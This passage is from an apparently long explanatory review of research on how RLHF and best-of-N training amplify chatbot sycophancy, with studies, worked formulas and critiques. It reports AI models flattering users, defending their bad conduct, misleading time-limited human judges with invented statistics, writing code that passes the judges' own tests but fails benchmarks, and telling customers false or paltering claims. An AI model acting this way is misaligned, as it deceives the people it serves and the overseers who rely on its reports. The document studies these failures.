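Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or, like the Reddit community, found the poster at fault. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to defend the participant's behaviour or to criticise it.

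Participants who received approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chats. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

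Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9–15% higher, trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. They don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. In the preprint, 7% of participants who had chatted with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, about the same as the 8% for the critical one.

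These results support the idea that people reward replies that feel supportive, but Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot. They told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though in a polite and empathic tone. Participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they enjoyed the approval. The researchers acknowledge this gap, but say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

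In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which a reasonable person could defend either side. A chatbot that condemned everything the participant had done wasn't necessarily giving better advice than one that defended it, so participants may have had good reason to rate the critical chatbot lower. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer bad advice, at least if the Reddit community judged those disputes correctly.

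Each participant also rated only one chatbot. In a side-by-side comparison, the flattery might be easier to recognise, or the honest reply might seem harsher.

The result may also depend on the question people are asked. Someone might like a chatbot that takes their side but feel they learn more from one that challenges them. "Which chatbot did you like?" and "Which taught you more?" could then produce different winners. The second question wouldn't measure correctness either, because people can feel they have learned something when they haven't.

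### When agreement is the right answer

Sometimes the user needs support. Someone whose dog has just died might write, "I should have taken her to the vet sooner." A chatbot usually can't know whether an earlier visit would have helped, and a list of missed symptoms would be cruel. The chatbot can say that the guilt is understandable without claiming that nothing could have been done. A rater can sensibly prefer this reply to a cold assessment.

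Sharma and colleagues' regression showed that raters also reward truth. Because users are often right, a preference for agreement could come largely from cases where the chatbot should agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this on three collections of comparisons: Anthropic's helpfulness data, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. A language model first classified each user's claims as valid, wrong, contested or impossible to verify. It then rated every reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time.

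The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Arena data and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

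Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters generally prefer agreement. This seems right for Community Alignment, where raters leaned slightly against agreement with wrong moral claims. The conclusion is harder to accept for Arena, where the same kind of claim produced the largest figure in the table. That figure may be unreliable, because the researchers reported results for any group with more than 100 examples, and this group may have been small. But it matches Cheng and colleagues' finding that people gave better ratings to replies that defended bad behaviour in imagined disputes.

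The effect of stakes also differed between the two datasets. On Arena, the lean towards agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Arena's voters are real users choosing what they like, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing users. Someone playing a user may find it easier to accept that the user is wrong.

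The comparison doesn't adjust for reply length, clarity or model strength, so agreement may not have caused the votes.

### Separating warmth from false agreement

A sycophantic reply is often friendly as well as wrong, so people who vote for it could be voting for its friendliness. To find out, researchers have to vary friendliness and correctness separately. Here are four possible replies to the user who thinks cats' eyes make their own light.

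| Tone | Agrees with the user | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Well spotted! Yes, their eyes make their own light." | "Lots of people think so, and it does look that way! In fact, a layer behind the retina reflects light." |
| Plain | "Yes, their eyes make their own light." | "No, a layer behind the retina reflects light." |

If raters prefer a warm correction of a false claim to a plain one, they like warmth. If they prefer warm agreement with the claim to the warm correction, they are rewarding the false claim, either because they believe it or because they like agreement.

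The researchers also need cases where the user is right. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% of the time when the user is wrong. These raters are mostly following the facts. If the figures were 80% and 75%, the raters would be rewarding agreement almost regardless of the facts. The overall rate at which raters choose the agreeing reply can't distinguish the two groups, because it also depends on how often users are right.

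One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments used a similar design for judgements of people's conduct. They wrote approving and critical replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one, and divided 804 people among the four versions. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt, how willing they were to apologise or how highly they rated the reply. Approval affected all three, so these participants were rewarding the verdict rather than the friendly wording.

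In another experiment, the researchers kept the replies the same but told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the author more and rated the replies higher. But approval changed participants' views of the dispute about as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system. Labelling a flattering reply as AI-written therefore doesn't seem to protect people from its influence.

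Tone does seem to matter when people judge facts. Yazan and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Perhaps people who can't check a fact treat tone as a clue to the chatbot's reliability, but pay more attention to the verdict when the subject is their own behaviour. These studies measured belief and trust, though, not which of two replies people would choose.

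PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a study in which people discussed political issues with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. In the third experiment, with 1,183 participants, some chatbots supported their position with facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making people's attitudes more extreme, while validation was mainly responsible for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Enjoyment ratings would therefore miss much of the effect on people's beliefs.

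Even if raters can value warmth without valuing false agreement, a chatbot may learn the two together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

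## How training on rankings magnifies their biases

In the example about cats' eyes, the joke beat the correct answer in 55% of votes. Training pushes a chatbot towards answers with a high reward, and the joke's reward is slightly higher than the correct answer's. If training pushes hard enough, that slight lead can produce a chatbot that jokes almost every time, whereas one that copied the voters' taste might joke about half the time.

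### From a small lead to a large share

RLHF usually balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model. The trained chatbot should maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is 0 if training changed nothing. A larger β (beta) increases the optimisation pressure by reducing the penalty for moving away from the old model.

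At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This is true when reward − (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) comes to the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting chatbot gives either the joke or the correct answer, and jokes 20% of the time. The odds of a joke are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Based on the votes, the joke's reward is 0.20 higher than the correct answer's, so training multiplies these odds by exp(β × 0.20). With β = 5, the multiplier is 2.72, which raises the odds to 0.68 and the share of jokes to 40%. With β = 10, the multiplier is 7.39 and the share is 65%.

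Best-of-N magnifies the bias more. A joke outranks a correct answer whenever the N drafts include both, so the user sees a correct answer only if all N drafts are correct. That happens with probability 0.8^N, so the share of jokes is 1 − 0.8^N.

| Method | Pressure | Share of jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | none | 20% |
| RLHF | β = 1 | 23% |
| RLHF | β = 5 | 40% |
| RLHF | β = 10 | 65% |
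| RLHF | β = 20 | 93% |
| Best-of-N | N = 2 | 36% |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 59% |
| Best-of-N | N = 16 | 97% |

The size of the joke's lead matters for RLHF but not for best-of-N. If the joke had won only 50.1% of votes, RLHF with β = 10 would raise its share from 20% to just under 21%. Best-of-16 would still show a joke 97% of the time.

A reward lead of 0.20 corresponds to winning 55% of votes, so RLHF multiplies the starting odds by (55/45)^β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule and describes training as raising people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. At the 100th power, the chatbot in this example would practically never give the correct answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". At a pressure equivalent to β = 10, an answer that 70% of people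 prefer can make up more than 99% of the output.

These figures assume training continues until it brings no further gains. Developers often stop earlier, and real reward models don't reproduce the vote odds exactly.

The example also assumes that all jokes have the same reward, and that all correct answers do too. In practice some jokes aren't funny and some correct answers are unusually clear. Suppose the rewards in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the jokes' average is still 0.20 higher. The RLHF figures stay the same, because the spread affects both groups equally. But best-of-16 now shows a joke only about 26% of the time, since the highest-scoring draft is usually an unusually good correct answer. So a small lead in average reward makes best-of-N almost certain to pick a joke only when that lead is large compared with the other differences between drafts.

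### Biases that grow inside the reward model

A reward model can exaggerate the voters' bias, not just reproduce it, even before anyone uses it to train a chatbot. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. When the researchers mixed in comparisons that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Perhaps the other comparisons favoured or disfavoured lists so weakly that a small, consistent set was enough to shift the model's preference.

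*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to the training data of widely used reward models and suggests that ordinary RLHF magnifies subtle patterns. These biases can then carry over to the chatbot. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), sample answers from two chatbots were longer and had more bold text and more paragraphs after the chatbots were trained on pairs of answers that an ordinary reward model had judged.

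Collecting more votes cancels out raters' random mistakes but not a bias that most of them share, because the average will lean the same way however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this argument to working conditions in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). For instance, raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer more comforting replies. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal this bias, because they would share it. The effect is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured its size in real preference data.

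*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour conventional text, meaning text the starting model was already likely to write, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the votes perfectly would still reproduce this bias.

### ChatGPT's goblins

A habit of OpenAI's models is a rare public example of a small reward having large effects. With GPT-5.1, the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a signal meant to reward good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors.

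The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblin mentions rose again in that model, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

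This case shows that rewarding a harmless flourish in one small part of a product can change how a model writes elsewhere, and that the habit can remain after the personality that produced it is gone. It isn't evidence about human votes, because the published figures don't show that raters liked goblins.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same reweighting formula to work out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

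Their first theorem concerns covariance, a measure of whether two things tend to rise and fall together. Agreement becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with exp(β × reward) among the starting model's replies, and less common if the covariance is negative. When every reply either agrees or corrects, this becomes

change in the share of agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of agreeing replies, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among them, m₀ is the same average among the corrections, and Z is the average over all replies. The formula works for any behaviour. For jokes with β = 5, setting the correct answer's reward to 0 gives m₁ = 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.34. The share of jokes therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40% as before.

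Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that a reply's weight depends on its rank. If a reply scores at least as high as a fraction U of the starting model's replies, its weight is U^(N−1). With N = 16, a reply at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.86, one at the 90th has 0.21, and one at the 50th has 0.00003, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which replies rank at the very top.

Under weak pressure, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

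Under strong pressure, a few exceptional replies can outweigh the average. In an example adapted from one of theirs, every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. The starting model agrees half the time. Training raises agreement to 70% with β = 1, but only to 60% with β = 2, and lowers it to 20% with β = 3, because the few excellent corrections count for more as β rises. Likewise, if one rare style of flattery earns an enormous reward, strong pressure can make a chatbot sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average.

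*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of this danger. A chatbot has three possible answers, and the worst makes up only 2% of its output. The reward model gives the better of the other two a higher reward, so it looks sound in 98% of cases. But it wrongly scores a feature of the worst answer so highly that this answer gets the highest reward of all. Training that strongly optimizes for reward then makes the worst answer common.

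### From votes to the reward gap

The next step is to find out which votes produce a reward gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can do so directly, since a vote between two agreeing replies doesn't set agreement against correction. For each of these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, and average them over the replies the starting model would produce:

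bias = average of ln(P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correction wins))

If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, this number equals the mean reward gap.

The bias favours agreeing with the user, whatever the user believes. Raters could prefer answers that agree with users who think a tax cut will work, and also answers that agree with users who think it won't. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of user can look politically balanced and still teach a reward model to reward agreement.

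Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction, because log-odds also reflect how heavily it loses. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections in 60% of votes, while the tenth is so obviously absurd that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of votes overall. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary replies and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Very weak training pressure would therefore slightly reduce agreement.

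This exception matters less in practice than it may seem. In the same example, agreement starts to increase once β is above about 0.1, and with β = 1 it rises from 50% to 57%. Training removes the absurd replies and leaves the persuasive flattery that raters preferred.

Real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the reward gap can have the opposite sign to the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still has the higher average reward if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If the true and predicted win rates all lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, the guarantee requires a bias above 0.22. A 55% preference for agreement gives a bias of 0.20, which is slightly too small for the guarantee, though it might well produce a gap anyway.

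### A starting model that knows the answer

The factor p × (1 − p) in the formula is largest when the starting model agrees half the time, and close to 0 when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects. A model that almost always corrects the claim that cats' eyes make light produces few sycophantic replies for training to reinforce. If it agrees with the user once in 1,000 replies and agreement has a reward lead of 0.20, RLHF with β = 10 raises the share of replies that agree from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

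Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the right answer effectively eliminates the amplification. That is reasonable for moderate pressure, but stronger pressure can overcome this protection. With β = 40, the same model would agree about 75% of the time, and if agreeing replies always scored higher, best-of-1,000 would select one 63% of the time. Under these formulas, only behaviour with a starting probability of exactly 0 can never become more likely.

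Users are also most likely to need correcting on questions that many people get wrong, and a model trained on people's writing may be unsure about some of those questions.

### Testing the prediction

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions from tests of factual knowledge that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to measure sycophancy. In some, the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure.

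For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies from a chatbot with hidden instructions to support the user, and 64 from the same chatbot with instructions to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was about the same for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model didn't solve the problem. On the other 60–70% of prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so training should reduce sycophancy there.

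The hidden instructions may have changed more than the verdict, because a chatbot told to support the user probably also sounds more encouraging and less hesitant. The researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of false belief. One asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer, so the reward model should favour agreement. The 30–40% figure is best taken as a rough estimate for these prompts.

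In the second test, the researchers checked whether the gap predicts how sycophancy changes as optimisation gets stronger. They divided the prompts into those where the reward was higher for agreement and those where it was higher for correction, then applied best-of-N to the ordinary replies of a different chatbot. As N increased, sycophancy rose in the first set and fell in the second, as the theory predicts.

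The same reward model measured the gap and chose the replies, so some match was likely. More usefully, a gap measured on replies written on instruction to be sycophantic or corrective also predicted the direction for replies that another chatbot wrote without those instructions. A version of that chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the one without it, but a single pair of models can't show how often RLHF has this effect.

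### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ

The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or 0 if this number is negative. If every agreeing reply scores exactly 0.20 more than every correction, λ is 0.20 and the advantage disappears. The researchers prove that, of all the chatbots no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the chatbot learned from the votes, by that measure of closeness. But if the starting model already agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the penalty leaves it at 30%.

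Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Developers could use an AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a simple classifier applied to the chatbot's internal activity. All of them would have trouble detecting agreement in a reply that accepts the user's framing without saying "you're right." Training would also reward the chatbot for agreeing in ways the detector misses.

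Developers also have to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. Identifying false beliefs is hard in users' everyday questions, though easy when developers work from a prepared list of misconceptions.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a partial way around this. They had a language model compare a chatbot's reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the new replies reach a different verdict, the chatbot was probably following the user. The language model can check this without knowing who is right. Sycophancy was one of 89 qualities in their reward, each scored and weighted separately.

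The researchers first estimated the weights from AI rankings guided by principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. For one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight on sycophancy was still positive, so the reward would have encouraged it. With an ordinary reward model they would not have seen this, but here they could see the weight and change it.

They then asked the models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Penalising sycophancy brought the two ratings much closer together in all three models, including for written arguments, which weren't in the training. Some difference remained, partly because sycophancy was scored imprecisely. Gaebler and colleagues also trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring replies from a fixed set. They didn't test whether the penalty still works under reinforcement learning,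 where a chatbot can keep searching for replies that the scoring gets wrong.

### Users who rate replies to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training on users' votes on replies to their own prompts would produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on other people's votes. Users believe any false claim they sincerely made in a prompt, whereas an independent rater may know better.

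They didn't test this, and the existing comparisons give it mixed support. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, Arena users and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement by similar amounts overall, but Arena users favoured agreement with wrong claims about morality and relationships much more strongly. The two datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. A proper test would show the same replies to the people who asked the questions and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each set of votes.

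### When a higher reward means a worse answer

Reward over-optimisation is a related problem in which a chatbot's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human votes would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models.

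True quality first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the results closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: true quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a describes the early gains and b the later losses, and both depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at d = a / b. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the losses smaller. The best-of-N curve, fitted to experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, then predicted the results for 60,000.

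A likely cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a chatbot trained with it will keep adding text after the extra text stops helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model has to predict existing votes well and also be reliable for the unusual answers that optimisation will produce.

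The penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't solve this in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the problem and may have made it worse.

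Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the greatest improvement a reward model can support grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 40%. The KL distance that developers can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

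Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so both studies measure how far a chatbot departs from what the voters want. In the example about cats' eyes, the voters want the joke. A chatbot that went from 20% jokes to 97% would count as improved, and more of the same votes would only let developers push it there with more confidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the errors that arise when people's choices don't match what they intend.

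## What happened when models were trained on approval

In several experiments, researchers have trained models on people's approval and then checked the models' answers against the facts to see how raters' mistakes affect a chatbot. OpenAI ran into the problem in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### Optimising for Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. Anthropic had fitted it to human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers measured how often or how strongly an assistant

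- praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it ("feedback sycophancy")
- changed its answer to a factual question to match the user's guess ("answer sycophancy")
- repeated a user's mistake, for example by discussing a poem by John Donne as the work of Sylvia Plath ("mimicry")

The first test used best-of-N sampling, in which an earlier Claude model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and the reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Choosing from more replies reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry, so the reward model improved the replies on these two measures.

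The reward model could have improved the replies more. When the researchers started each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful responses and the assistant agreed, the same model consistently chose less sycophantic replies. It could evidently recognise many sycophantic replies, but it didn't normally penalise them enough.

A tougher test used the 266 misconceptions from the previous experiment. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each one, and a few of these corrected the user anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because there was no truthful one to choose. Claude 2's reward model picked one about 75% of the time, so it passed over a truthful reply for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions. Some of those choices may have been defensible, because a few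 of these misconceptions are debatable.

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased, although mimicry fell under best-of-N with the same reward model. They did not explain the difference, but the two procedures used different starting models and prompts, and Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that a reward's effect depends on what the starting model tends to write.

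Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy must have come from earlier stages, when it learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Rankings are still partly responsible, because the sycophancy remained after reinforcement learning, and a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it.

### Approval without correctness

Sharma and colleagues measured what the assistant wrote. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also measured whether people believed it. They distinguished three quantities:

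- **correctness**: whether the answer is right, according to an answer key or a full set of tests
- **human approval**: whether a person with limited time judges it to be right
- **training reward**: the automatic score that stands in for human approval during training

Developers hope that all three rise together. The danger is that the training reward and human approval rise while correctness stays where it was.

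The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for that problem, 34 on average.

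For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Arena and the other to people's judgements of arguments about passages like these. They didn't have enough human judgements to do the same for programming. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

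People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

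| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

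Harder questions don't explain the last column, because the researchers calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People didn't try less hard either, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, the reading model often invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selected lines from the passage. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to confirm it.

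Before training, the programming model's wrong programs used to fail the first test people wrote. After training, they could pass every test people wrote. One program passed four tests written by the person judging it but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The code had also become more tangled, with fewer small, named functions to help a reader follow it. People who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which it was likely to pass.

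For comparison, the researchers also rewarded the models for correct answers. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the reading experiment and found two serious faults in it. One was that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

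The model that was supposed to answer the questions didn't receive most of each passage either, because the training code cut passages off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and its answer was no in about 86–88% of cases. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Under these conditions, training could make the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate.

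They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from restoring the missing text.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the criticism, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that other developers also shorten texts to save computing power. It says it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to read a long article for every answer.

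The second point is a good one, because a rater who votes on a summary without opening the document is in much the same position as this reward model. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally treat as a bug. The original paper also called the training standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

The reading result is therefore good evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can tell which answer is right. It is poor evidence about how often this happens when the chatbot has the information it needs. The corrected experiment suggests that, in that case, being right may be the easiest way to earn a high reward.

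Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human readers, so the criticism leaves open whether their corrected model's wrong answers had become more convincing. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and a chatbot could become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong.

The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so the result is evidence about weak checks in general more than about votes.

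Both experiments used models that were small even by 2024 standards. A stronger model would answer more questions correctly, leaving fewer errors to hide, but it would also produce more persuasive arguments for the errors that remained. Readers had only three minutes, too little time to read a 5,000-token passage, so they had to search it for evidence, and the trained model was good at supplying some. They would probably have caught many more mistakes with an hour per question, though few raters are given that much time.

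### A shop assistant that says yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a task in which the chatbot sometimes did have the facts. It played a shop assistant serving a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a phone that supports 5G, but could see only the prices. The chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

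The researchers compared small models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8b, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| The chatbot's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

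The chatbot described its information correctly in about 71% of all scenarios before training and about 44% afterwards. Satisfaction rose, however. More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

A model might make false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To test this, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer, which they treated as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

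index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. After RLHF, the index was 0.285 higher and the model mostly just said yes. Its beliefs had changed less than its claims, so confusion about the facts can't be the main explanation.

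The trained model also did more "paltering", which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, so a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss it. An adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk is paltering. When customers' decisions were scored by how well the purchase suited them, paltering lowered the scores nearly twice as much after RLHF as before.

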